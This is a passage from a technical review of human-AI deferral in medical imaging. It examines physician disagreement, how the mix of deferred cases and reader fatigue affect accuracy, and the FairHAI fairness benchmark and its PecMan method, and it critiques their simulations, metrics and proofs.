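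The researchers attributed 2.4% of the variation in the judgments to differences in how strict physicians were, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case or chance. They treat this remainder as disagreement, but it also includes real differences in quality, since some answers meet a criterion and others plainly don't. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that such differences make up roughly a quarter of the remainder. The 2.4% figure for physician strictness is more reliable, and it suggests that replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would achieve little.

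For a subset of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded why the conversation was uncertain:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing or unclear information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Physicians can agree that an answer handles an open question well, so this result may not carry over to diagnosis, where they must choose an answer themselves. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

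Contested cases would be hard for a system to identify in advance. The best predictor based on the text and simple features such as length had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast this with an AUC of 0.78 in earlier work on retinal photographs, so a rejector may predict disagreement better for images than for written advice. The data also cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments, because 94% of the cases had only two graders and no physician judged the same case twice.

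## How deferral changes the people deferred to: a 2026 experiment

Most deferral benchmarks store an expert's answer to each case and look it up whenever a method defers that case. The stored answer is the same whether the expert would have seen the case in a mixed list or after forty similar ones. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people are this consistent. The researchers first measured which cases deferral methods pass on, then gave people lists with different mixes of cases and compared their accuracy.

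### Why deferral over-selects the rare class

The first part used chest X-rays, and the task was to detect a pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. Pesenti and colleagues compared three deferral methods. *Selective prediction* defers the films on which the classifier is least confident. *Compare confidence* compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the human's. *Realizable surrogate*, from a 2023 paper by Mozannar and colleagues, trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

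Only 3.21% of the training films showed a pneumothorax. When each method was set to defer about 10% of all films, the realizable surrogate method deferred 38% of the films with a pneumothorax, the compare confidence method 46%, and selective prediction 48%.

This happens because a classifier's confidence depends on how common the disease was in training as well as on the film itself. At a prevalence of 3.21%, the odds of a pneumothorax before looking at the film are about 1 to 30. If a film shows a faint line that is 30 times as common with a pneumothorax as without one, that evidence cancels the low starting odds, and the classifier gives a probability of 50%, its lowest possible confidence. Equally strong evidence against a pneumothorax would give a 99.9% probability that the film is clear. If half the training films had shown the disease, the classifier's confidence would have been 97%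 in both cases. Films with the rare disease are therefore overrepresented among the least confident answers, which are the ones a method defers.

Deferral is meant to pass such films to the radiologist, and doing so doesn't necessarily make the radiologist's list lopsided. If pneumothorax was as rare in the test films as in training, about 32 of 1,000 films would show it, and the 100 deferred films would include between 12 and 16 of those. The radiologist's list would still be mostly clear films, but it would be more balanced than the full set.

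The under-represented class can take over the list when it is rare in training but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing training examples of one class from three other datasets. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases before and after, with 10% of cases deferred:

| | Selective prediction | Compare confidence | Realizable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
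| Galaxy images, two classes | 53%, then 91% | 46%, then 67% | 51%, then 90% |
| Tweets, three classes | 47%, then 92% | 50%, then 90% | 47%, then 93% |
| Everyday photographs, ten classes | 7%, then 27% | 7%, then 33% | 6%, then 30% |

A hospital could see the same effect if it bought software trained where a disease was rare and used it in a clinic where the disease was common.

### The galaxy experiment

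For the second part, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the experiment's browser tab at most once. Each participant classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI had passed these images to a human. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a balanced list (75 images of each kind), a mostly smooth list (135 smooth and 15 non-smooth) or a mostly non-smooth list (15 smooth and 135 non-smooth). All three lists drew on the same pool of images. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

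| | Balanced list | Mostly smooth list | Mostly non-smooth list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 72 | 81 |
| Accuracy on smooth images | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth images | about 78% | 86% | about 65% |
| Accuracy on all images | 75% | 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind of image was common in their list and better on the rare kind, although the rise for smooth images, from 72% to 79%, was not statistically significant. Accuracy stayed level from the first 50 images to the last 50, so practice and tiredness are unlikely explanations.

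The type of list had no significant main effect on accuracy (P = 0.735), but its interaction with the kind of galaxy was significant (P < 0.001). The main-effect test gives both kinds of galaxy equal weight, however many of each a participant saw. Averaged that way, accuracy was 75%, 74% and 72%, because the losses on one kind roughly cancelled the gains on the other. The bottom row shows a ten-point drop because participants with a lopsided list saw nine common images for every rare one, so most of their answers were about the kind of galaxy on which accuracy had dropped. When Pesenti and colleagues left the kind of galaxy out of the model, the type of list did have a significant effect (P = 0.007).

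The drop is large enough to distort a benchmark's results. A benchmark that stored people's answers from the balanced list and replayed them for the lopsided ones would have predicted 73% accuracy on the mostly smooth list and 77% on the mostly non-smooth one, which is 8 and 11 points too high. If the AI were right on 70% of these images, the replayed answers would favour deferring them to people, even though the people who received them were right less than 70% of the time.

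### Rare targets and runs of the same answer

Earlier research on rare targets might have suggested the opposite result. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a cancer on a mammogram, miss it more often than they would if it were common, which is called the prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30% or more.

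Pesenti and colleagues instead favour the test-taker's effect, named after students who doubt their answers when a multiple-choice exam seems to have the same correct option too many times in a row. A student who expects a mixture may switch to another option to break up the run. This effect should lower accuracy on the common class, as happened here, whereas the prevalence effect should lower it on the rare class.

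The mix of answers fits this account. On the mostly smooth list, participants called about 57% of the images smooth, although 90% were. On the mostly non-smooth list, they called about 61% non-smooth. Random misclassification would also pull these figures towards 50%, but only to 67% and 73% at the error rates from the balanced list.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. On both lopsided lists, but not on the balanced one, a switch was more likely to be wrong if it followed a longer run of identical answers. The researchers take this as a sign that long runs made people doubt their own judgment.

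But lopsided lists would produce that pattern even if nobody paid attention to runs. On the mostly smooth list, most long runs are of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because few images are non-smooth. If each participant had answered every image independently of their earlier answers, with the accuracy in the table, switches would have been right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. The analysis of switches therefore adds little to the evidence from accuracy by class.

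Prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a category as it becomes rare, would also produce these errors. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. When blue dots became rare and participants got no feedback, they began to call more of the purplish dots blue. Someone who sees few non-smooth galaxies might likewise start to find structure in smooth ones. Accuracy by class can't separate this from the test-taker's effect.

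### From galaxies to clinics

Feedback often determines which way people shift. If a reader says "no" to most images and hears that she was right, she learns that the disease is rare and becomes slower to report it. Without feedback, she may wonder whether she is missing cases. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a larger prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues gave no feedback, so their result doesn't contradict the older findings.

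Experiments with medical images suggest that clinicians may react less than the galaxy participants did. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, to identify blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When blasts fell from 50% of the images to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found much the same in an online study of skin lesions with 803 participants, many of them medical students. They missed more melanomas with feedback when melanomas were rare, but without feedback they became very slightly more willing to report one, a change that could easily be chance.

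These mixes were less extreme than 90 to 10, so a more lopsided list might still affect clinicians. Galaxies are also hard to classify with certainty. The right answer was a majority vote of volunteers, and the researchers kept images on which as few as 60% of them had agreed. A radiologist has years of training, a patient who could come to harm and some idea of how common the disease is. Knowing how common the disease is can produce the prevalence effect without any feedback, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which this apparently happened among experts.

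This complicates one remedy that Pesenti and colleagues propose, warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. A warning might stop readers from expecting an even split. But Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a blast after being told that blasts were rare. In a clinic, a warning could lead to fewer false alarms but more missed disease.

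The galaxy experiment is still good evidence that the mix of images in a list can change people's answers, because the researchers assigned the lists at random and used the same images in all of them. It is weak evidence about how much, or in which direction, radiologists' answers would change. It also doesn't test the change that deferral would make to the radiologist's chest X-rays, which would raise the share showing a pneumothorax from about 3% to perhaps 14%. The research on rare targets suggests that she would become more willing to report a pneumothorax, so she would catch more of them and raise more false alarms.

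### Deferral to readers who tire

A reader's answers may also depend on how many cases she has already read. Workload limits, such as those in FiFAR, restrict the number of cases but assume that accuracy stays constant up to the limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for fatigue when deciding whether to defer.

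FALCON counts the cases that the person has read so far in a session, n. Cases that the AI decides add nothing to the count. In the simulation, accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) · (n / n_peak)², up to the peak

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))), after the peak

Here n_peak is the case at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the case at which it falls fastest, and k sets how steeply it falls. For images of colon tissue, Zhang and colleagues drew the starting accuracy from 80–90%, the peak from 90–100% and the floor from 60–70%. With a peak of 95% at the fifth case, a floor of 65%, n_mid = 40 and k = 0.1, a pathologist would be right 80% of the time at the 40th case and 69% at the 60th.

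Each deferral therefore lowers accuracy on later cases. Suppose this pathologist has read 40 images and will receive 20 more. An extra image now would push each of those 20 one step further down the curve, and the losses add up to 80% − 69%, or 0.11 errors. The extra image is worth sending only if she is at least 11 percentage points more likely than the AI to get it right. This threshold works like the charge c in the basic deferral rule, except that it changes during the session.

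FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions instead of calculating this charge directly. It earns a point for each right answer, and a penalty grows whenever the share of cases sent to the person leaves a set range, such as 55–65% for a target coverage of about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of images, in sessions of 100 or 200. The table shows the area under the accuracy-coverage curve:

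| | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Mouse bone | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Photographs that evoke emotions | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Everyday images, 100 classes | 74.0% | 71.0% |

On the everyday images, FALCON's advantage depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. With every method trained for each fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the person's accuracy stayed high, 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points when accuracy fell rapidly. When accuracy stayed high, sharing the work did no better than leaving it all to one party. Much of the complementarity in these tests thus comes from the simulated fatigue, because a person who reads every image spends much of the session exhausted.

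Zhang and colleagues based the shape of the fatigue curves on general psychological research into skill and mental workload, not on data from clinicians, and chose the ranges themselves. The simulated person's errors are random, with no image harder than another. The only check against clinical data uses a curve from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which found that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. Zhang and colleagues take a decline from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms from that curve and apply it to the colon images, where FALCON again did best.

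This check still involves no pathologist, and it may misread the mammography data. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues note in *The time course of cancer detection performance* that Cowley and Gale's data came from test sets, not routine screening. They think the pattern fits readers who become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. Such readers miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, whereas FALCON's simulated person makes more errors of every kind.

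Routine screening data look very different from FALCON's curves. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 readers who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Over 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they caught did not change. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th mammogram, and they read faster. In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings and found a small loss in sensitivity, from 88.6% at the 10th mammogram to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Those sensitivity figures exclude cancers that both readers missed.

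Neither study found anything like a fall from 95% accuracy to 65%. However, the English readers could choose when to take a break, so they may have stopped before they tired, and nearly all the mammograms in both countries were normal. A deferred list contains the cases that are hard for the AI, and these could be more tiring to read. In FALCON, every case tires the reader equally, a simplification that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring how quickly clinicians tire on a deferred list would require a prospective test in which they read the cases a deferral system sends them, in the order they arrive.

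## FairHAI, a 2026 benchmark for accuracy, fairness and clinician involvement

FairHAI comes closest so far to a joint benchmark, because it scores accuracy, gaps between patient groups and clinician involvement on the same images. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues introduced it in their 2026 paper, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis*. They found that no earlier benchmark covered all three together with workload limits and disagreement. They also presented PecMan, a method that scored highest on all four of the benchmark's datasets. However, FairHAI uses only simulated clinicians, whose mistakes are simpler than those of FiFAR's analysts, and this limits what a hospital can learn from the benchmark's scores.

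### Four datasets and a simulated clinician

Zhang and colleagues reduced each of four public datasets to one yes-or-no question and two patient groups:

| Dataset | Question | Images in each group | Share positive | Simulated clinician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Malignant? | 5,400 male, 4,548 female | 14% | 98% |
| CMMD (mammograms) | Cancer? | 3,796 aged 55 or under, 1,356 over 55 | 51% | 92% (55 or under), 98% (over 55) |
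| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Any finding? | 132,205 male, 90,588 female | 90% | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Any finding? | 224,596 White, 146,359 non-White | 60% | 95% |

The two-way labels hide important distinctions. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) counted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, as benign. FairHAI has exactly the same numbers of benign and malignant skin images, so it almost certainly does the same. The non-White group in *Fair Distillation* combines Black and Asian patients. If a model served only one of these groups badly, the measured gap would understate the problem.

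Zhang and colleagues simulate a clinician by flipping the correct label at a fixed rate. They set this rate about three percentage points below the error rate of the AI model they started from, citing a meta-analysis of fracture detection. The simulated clinician is therefore always better on average than that AI, so FairHAI never tests a clinician who is worse than the AI. In Collab-CXR, the AI outperformed most of the radiologists when judged by the specialists' standard.

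Flipping every label at the same rate also produces unrealistic simulated clinicians when most images are positive. CheXpert has about 200,600 films with a finding and 22,200 without. A clinician who is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds would report about 10,000 of the first and 21,100 of the second as normal. Nearly a third of the films reported as normal would then have a finding, so the clinician would be of little use for ruling out disease.

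In three of the datasets, the simulated clinician is equally accurate for both groups, so passing more images to the clinician tends to shrink the accuracy gap between them. Only the mammograms have a simulated clinician who is less accurate for one group, although Groh and colleagues found such gaps among real physicians diagnosing skin disease.

### Equity-scaled AUC

FairHAI measures fairness with equity-scaled AUC, which lowers a model's AUC when the groups' own AUCs differ from it. Masroor and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FairHAI, define it as

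equity-scaled AUC = AUC / (1 + average over groups of |AUC − AUC of the group|)

FairHAI reports an ordinary model for the skin images with an AUC of 0.8890 overall, 0.8826 for women and 0.8956 for men. The figures for women and men differ from the overall AUC by 0.0064 and 0.0066, an average of 0.0065. Dividing the overall AUC by 1 plus this average gives 0.8890 / 1.0065 = 0.8833.

Other researchers use different formulas under the same name. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, adds the differences instead of averaging them, which would give 0.8890 / 1.0130 = 0.8776. *FairMedFM* uses the standard deviation of the groups' AUCs. With two groups, the standard deviation is usually close to the average difference, but with eight groups, the sum of the differences could be several times larger than either. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formula and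 the number of groups match.

A model can score higher than another even if its AUC differs more between groups. A model with an AUC of 0.90 overall and in each of two groups gets a score of 0.900. A model with an AUC of 0.93 overall, 0.95 in one group and 0.91 in the other gets 0.93 / 1.02 = 0.912, so it ranks higher despite the 0.04 gap between groups.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, point out that AUCs calculated within groups can't show whether a model ranks people fairly across groups. Equity-scaled AUC detects this problem only indirectly, through the overall AUC. In the earlier example where one group's scores ran 0.10 lower, both groups had an AUC of 0.96, but the AUC for everyone together was 0.915, which lowered equity-scaled AUC to 0.876. An auditor could tell from that score that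 something was wrong, but not that the software had cleared sick patients in only one group. To show this, FairHAI would need to report missed disease and false alarms by group.

### The areas under the coverage curves

Zhang and colleagues calculate AUC and equity-scaled AUC at each level of coverage and take the area under each curve. A method with an AUC of 0.95 at every level would score 95%.

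Five of the methods Zhang and colleagues compare are AI models with no rule for deferring, so each gives only one point on the curve, at 100% coverage. For these, they draw a straight line from that point to the simulated clinician's score at 0% coverage, which makes the area the average of the two scores. The clinician's answers are yes or no, so their AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.98 on the skin images. An AI with an AUC of 0.90 would therefore get 94%, and one with 0.80 would get 89%, which halves the difference between them.

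The area also can't show whether a team achieved complementarity, which has to be checked on the curve itself. A method might beat both the AI and the clinician at 40% coverage and still have a modest area because it did badly at 90%.

### How PecMan divides the work

PecMan extends FairDi, the method in *Fair Distillation*, which trains a separate model for each patient group and uses those models to train a single final model. PecMan keeps the group models and learns when to use each one and when to involve the clinician.

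Training starts with a shared network, or backbone, that learns from all the images. Each image's weight in training is

weight = (1 − c) · (image weight) + c · (group weight)

The image weight is larger for images the model does badly on, and the group weight is larger for groups whose losses differ most from those of the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues set c to 0.5 at this stage. They then freeze the backbone and train a final layer for each group using only that group's images, with c set to 0.

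Next they train a gate and a consolidator together. For each image, the gate gives each group model and the clinician a weight between 0 and 1. The consolidator, another network, turns their weighted answers into a final one. Once the system is in use, the weights are rounded to 0 or 1, which determines whether each one contributes. The gate uses only the image, so the hospital doesn't need to record the patient's group at this point.

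In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a woman has a benign lesion. The model trained on men and the simulated clinician both classified it as malignant, while the model trained on women classified it as benign. The gate assigned 0.21 to the model trained on men, 0.61 to the clinician and 0.85 to the model trained on women, so only the last two contributed. The consolidator correctly classified the lesion as benign.

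A constraint meant to control coverage requires the gate's numbers for the group models to add up to at least a target ε, on average over the training images. As printed, this ensures that AI models take part but doesn't limit the clinician's work. In the woman's case, the two AI numbers add up to 1.06, well above a target of 0.5, yet the clinician still had to read the image. With a target of 50%, PecMan assigned 49.3% of the skin test images to group models, so the limit seems to work in practice, but the printed formula doesn't explain why.

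The gate was worse at matching patients to models. Of the images it assigned to a group model, about 30% went to the one trained on the other sex. This probably did little harm, since in *Fair Distillation* a model trained on men had an AUC of 0.948 on women, compared with 0.959 for a model trained on women. These results suggest that the group models are not very specialized, at least for skin lesions.

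### What the two propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues also offer two mathematical results about systems like PecMan. The first concerns regret, which is how much worse the system's expected loss on an image is than that of the best single option. Write Lⱼ for the expected loss of option j and L* for the lowest of these. The proposition states that

regret ≤ Σ wⱼ · (Lⱼ − L*) + δ

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and δ is an allowance for the consolidator's own errors. Suppose the two group models have expected losses of 0.10 and 0.20 and the clinician 0.04, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The sum is 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.055, so the system's loss is at most 0.095 + δ.

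The proof assumes that the consolidator's loss never exceeds the weighted average of the options' losses by more than δ. The proposition then follows just by taking expectations and subtracting L*. The assumption holds with δ = 0 if the system averages predictions and the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are. But PecMan's consolidator is a neural network, and the proof doesn't limit how large its δ may be. The bound also allows the system to be worse than its best member, so it doesn't establish complementarity.

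The second proposition bounds the gap in expected loss between groups. It assumes that, on every image, the gate's choice is within some allocation error of the best available option. The gap is then at most the gap under perfect allocation plus the larger of the groups' average allocation errors. For example, if perfect allocation would give losses of 0.04 in one group and 0.10 in the other, and the average allocation errors are 0.03 and 0.01, the gap is at most 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09.

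The last step of the printed proof adds the two groups' errors, which would give 0.10. The tighter bound is still correct if the weights add up to 1, because a weighted average can't be lower than the best option. The more serious limitation is that the bound omits coverage. If the clinician is the best option on every image but can read only half of them, the allocation error on the other half can't be zero. The proposition doesn't show how much this error grows as coverage rises, or which group bears it.

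### The results

Zhang and colleagues compared PecMan with eight other methods. ERM is ordinary training, and GroupDRO and SWAD are two of the methods that Zong and colleagues tested in MEDFAIR. FIS uses the weighting from PecMan's first stage. DCE (dependent cross-entropy) trains a classifier and its deferral rule together. Fair L2D adds a fairness penalty to deferral, as Madras and colleagues did, and LECODU is the successor to LECOMH. In the table, the first figure is the area under the AUC curve and the second is the area under the equity-scaled AUC curve, both in percent:

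| | Skin lesions | Mammograms | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI models without a deferral rule* | | | | |
| ERM | 91.3 / 90.5 | 88.3 / 84.2 | 91.2 / 91.6 | 90.5 / 90.3 |
| GroupDRO | 92.3 / 91.7 | 84.4 / 80.5 | 90.7 / 90.6 | 90.2 / 90.0 |
| SWAD | 94.5 / 94.2 | 85.2 / 81.2 | 92.0 / 91.9 | 90.9 / 90.7 |
| FIS | 95.2 / 95.0 | 90.6 / 87.1 | 91.3 / 91.0 | 91.3 / 91.0 |
| FairDi | 95.9 / 95.6 | 91.0 / 87.6 | 91.5 / 91.4 | 91.4 / 91.0 |
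| *Methods that use the clinician* | | | | |
| DCE | 91.6 / 90.6 | 86.2 / 82.5 | 90.7 / 90.3 | 90.7 / 90.6 |
| Fair L2D | 94.0 / 93.6 | 92.0 / 88.6 | 91.7 / 91.5 | 91.0 / 90.8 |
| LECODU | 94.6 / 94.4 | 92.1 / 88.6 | 92.3 / 92.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 |
| PecMan | 97.6 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 89.7 | 93.8 / 93.5 | 93.0 / 92.2 |

PecMan led on both measures on every dataset, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues report that all the differences were statistically significant (P < 0.001).

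Some of this lead probably comes from better classifiers rather than better deferral. On the skin images and MIMIC-CXR, FairDi had a larger area under the AUC curve than DCE, Fair L2D and LECODU, even though it has no deferral rule and its curve is just a straight line. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving FairDi's final model a deferral rule, but only on the skin images. PecMan generally outperformed this combination too, which is the best evidence that the gate and the group models add something.

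PecMan came first on the fairness measure on MIMIC-CXR because its overall AUC was much higher than that of the other methods, even though it probably had the widest race gap of the nine. Including the fairness penalty in the score lowered its area by 0.79 points, compared with 0.13 to 0.40 for the others. On the mammograms, PecMan lost the least, 3.2 points compared with 3.4 to 4.0 for the others.

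The table's CheXpert entry for ERM can't be right. It lists an area of 91.21 for AUC and 91.56 for equity-scaled AUC, but the formula, whichever version is used, divides AUC by a number that is at least 1, so the second area can't exceed the first if both come from the same runs. The two figures may have been swapped, or one may be a typo. The other 35 pairs are in the right order, and correcting this one would not change PecMan's lead.

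ERM's result on the skin images is also lower than expected. An area of 91.3, with the clinician at 98, implies an AUC of about 0.85 for the AI alone, whereas *Fair Distillation* reports 0.889 for an ordinary model on the same dataset. Different training runs or test images might explain the gap, but a weak baseline makes every other method look better.

### Why a confidence threshold would be enough

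FairHAI can't test whether a system has learned what a particular clinician is good at, because its simulated clinicians are equally reliable whatever the image shows. If a clinician errs at a constant rate e, the deferral rule from the opening section simplifies to deferring when the AI's chance of being right is at most 1 − e. On the skin images, the ideal system defers whenever the AI is less than 98% confident, provided that its confidence matches how often it is right. To meet a coverage target, the hospital only has to move this threshold. The mammograms need two thresholds, 92% for younger patients and 98% for older ones, because the clinician's reliability there depends on the patient's age.

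FairHAI can still test whether a method can identify cases where its AI is likely to be wrong, and whether it does so equally well for both groups. But a method gains no advantage on this benchmark from being able to learn that one dermatologist is excellent at spotting melanoma and poor at telling apart two kinds of keratosis.

An obvious baseline would therefore be to defer the AI's least confident answers, which is the selective prediction that Pesenti and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues did not include it. The straight line they give to the AI models is roughly what a hospital would get by deferring at random, and the difference can be large. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 800 clear images and on 70% of 200 doubtful ones, and the clinician is right on 98% of both:

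| | AI errors | Clinician errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 68 | 0 | 93.2% |
| Defer 200 images at random | 54 | 4 | 94.2% |
| Defer the 200 doubtful images | 8 | 4 | 98.8% |
| Clinician decides everything | 0 | 20 | 98.0% |

The confidence threshold achieves complementarity without learning anything about the clinician. Adding it to FairDi would probably increase FairDi's area and might reduce or eliminate PecMan's lead.

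### Why independent errors favour combining answers

The simulated clinician's errors are also unrelated to the AI's, which favours methods that combine the two, though how much they gain depends on the measure. For accuracy on a yes-or-no question, with one AI and one such clinician, an ideal combination does no better than ideal deferral. Both methods give the shared answer when the AI and clinician agree, and otherwise choose the answer of whichever is more reliable on that image.

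Combining raises AUC much more, because a pair of one malignant and one benign image counts as half a point when both get the same score. A clinician who answers only yes or no produces many such ties. At 98% accuracy, the clinician is right about both images in 96.04% of pairs, wrong about both in 0.04%, and right about only one in 3.92%, producing a tie. The AUC is therefore 0.9604 + 0.0392 / 2 = 0.980.

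Now let an AI with an AUC of 0.93 break the ties. Because the clinician's errors are random, the AI ranks the tied pairs as well as any others, and the AUC becomes

0.9604 + 0.0392 × 0.93 = 0.997

The error rate seems to have fallen sharply, but the clinician's yes-or-no answers have not changed, and every patient would get the same diagnosis as before.

The gain would probably be smaller with real clinicians, because the AI often misjudges the same images they do, as Cino and colleagues found with skin lesions. If the AI ranked only 60% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUC in the example would be 0.984.

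This matters most at 0% coverage, where PecMan did especially well. Zhang and colleagues define 0% coverage as decisions made only by clinicians, and they give the AI-only models the clinician's score at that point. PecMan adds its group models' answers to the clinician's, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to this. A hospital might well want that arrangement, but part of the advantage could come from breaking ties.

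### Disagreement and workload

FairHAI doesn't measure disagreement between experts. PecMan can draw its clinician's answer from a set of several labels, but it uses only one per decision, and the benchmark scores that answer against a single correct label. Simulating a second clinician in the same way would not help much, because two clinicians who each err at random on 2% of skin images would disagree on about 4% of them, and no more often on difficult lesions than on easy ones.

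FairHAI uses coverage as a proxy for workload. At 50% coverage, clinicians would read half the images, but FairHAI doesn't specify how many clinicians would share them, who would be on duty or how many images would arrive in one morning, all of which FiFAR specifies. FairHAI's clinicians also don't tire or react to the mix of images they receive, so the benchmark can't detect the effects that Pesenti and colleagues looked for.

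### The reply, and what has followed

Zhang and colleagues defend the random flips as a standard assumption that is easy to analyse. They say the simulated answers make the test setting reproducible but don't fully reflect real clinical behaviour, including differences in expertise, bias and how people respond to AI. They leave tests with real clinicians to future work. Their discussion of these limits is a welcome addition, since the only limitation mentioned in what appears to be an earlier version of the paper is the need to train a model for each group.

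This is a reasonable defence of simulation in general, since a controlled setting lets researchers change one thing at a time and anyone can reproduce the errors by flipping labels at the same rate. It is weaker as a defence of this particular simulation, because FiFAR had already shown how to make errors depend on the case. If researchers ran FairHAI with several kinds of error, including ones that coincide with the AI's, they could see whether PecMan's lead depends on the random flips.

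Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that two groups per dataset can't represent patients who belong to several groups at once, and that training and evaluation still require group labels. As the number of groups grows, PecMan needs more models, each with fewer images to learn from.

A later benchmark from some of the same researchers addresses this problem but doesn't include clinicians. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cluster images by appearance and train the model to be fair across the clusters, without using patients' sex, age or skin type. Averaged over three datasets, this reduced FairDi's AUC gap between the usual patient groups from 8.2 to 6.7 points and slightly raised its overall AUC.

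Their results also suggest that FairHAI may be comparing the wrong groups. On the skin images, an ordinary model's AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across six of the clusters, and could not be calculated for the seventh, which had no malignant images. The AUC of the ordinary model in *Fair Distillation* differed by only about 0.01 between men and women. Some of the spread across clusters must be due to chance, because the seven clusters divide a test set of only about 1,000 images. The clusters also separate low-risk lesions from high-risk ones, which makes lesions within each cluster harder to rank. Even so, a deferral system could look fair to both sexes and still send dermatologists too few of the lesions its AI handles worst.

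## What the cases measure, what they omit and why it matters

None of the main benchmarks, datasets and studies measures everything a hospital would need to know before dividing diagnostic work between clinicians and an AI:

| | Real clinicians | Deferral | Complementarity | Subgroup gaps | Limit per reader | Several raters kept separate | Independent reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
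| Madras experiments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, records |
| MEDFAIR | No | No | No | AI only | No | No | Varies |
| Skin-tone experiment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Answers | Yes, separate panel |
| FiFAR | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Answers, simulated | By construction |
| CoDoC | Yes, past decisions | Yes | Yes | Age and breast density | No | Partly | Yes, biopsy |
| MASAI and PRAIM | Yes | Partly | Partly | Age and breast density | No | Partly | Yes, biopsy |
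| Collab-CXR | Yes | In later studies | Yes | Age and sex, few patients | No | Answers and labels | Yes, separate panel |
| LECOMH | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Answers | No |
| Galaxy experiment | No, laypeople | Yes | No | No | No | Answers | Yes, volunteers' vote |
| FairHAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | By construction |

A "yes" for complementarity means researchers compared the human-AI team with both the AI alone and people alone, whether or not the team performed better. "Partly" means they made only one of these comparisons. "Answers" means the data include several people's individual answers to a case, but the reference standard is a single label. "By construction" means researchers generated the simulated experts' errors from the reference labels, so those labels are correct by definition.

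Only FiFAR limits how many cases each reader receives, and it has no clinicians. Only Collab-CXR keeps the individual opinions behind its reference standard, but it has too few patients for precise comparisons between groups. CoDoC used real readers' decisions, but the readers had made them without CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical.

### Why researchers tested these things separately

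Research on fairness and research on deferral have developed largely separately. *FairMedFM* cites six earlier efforts to benchmark fairness in medical imaging and compares itself with other fairness research. Pesenti and colleagues list multiple experts, multiple tasks and robustness among recent directions in learning to defer, but not fairness or workload. They also believe they are the first to study both which cases deferral selects and how that selection affects the people who receive those cases. The separation isn't complete, since Krishnaram Kenthapadi worked on both the fair deferral methods of Keswani and colleagues and a theory of fairness in human-AI teams described below.

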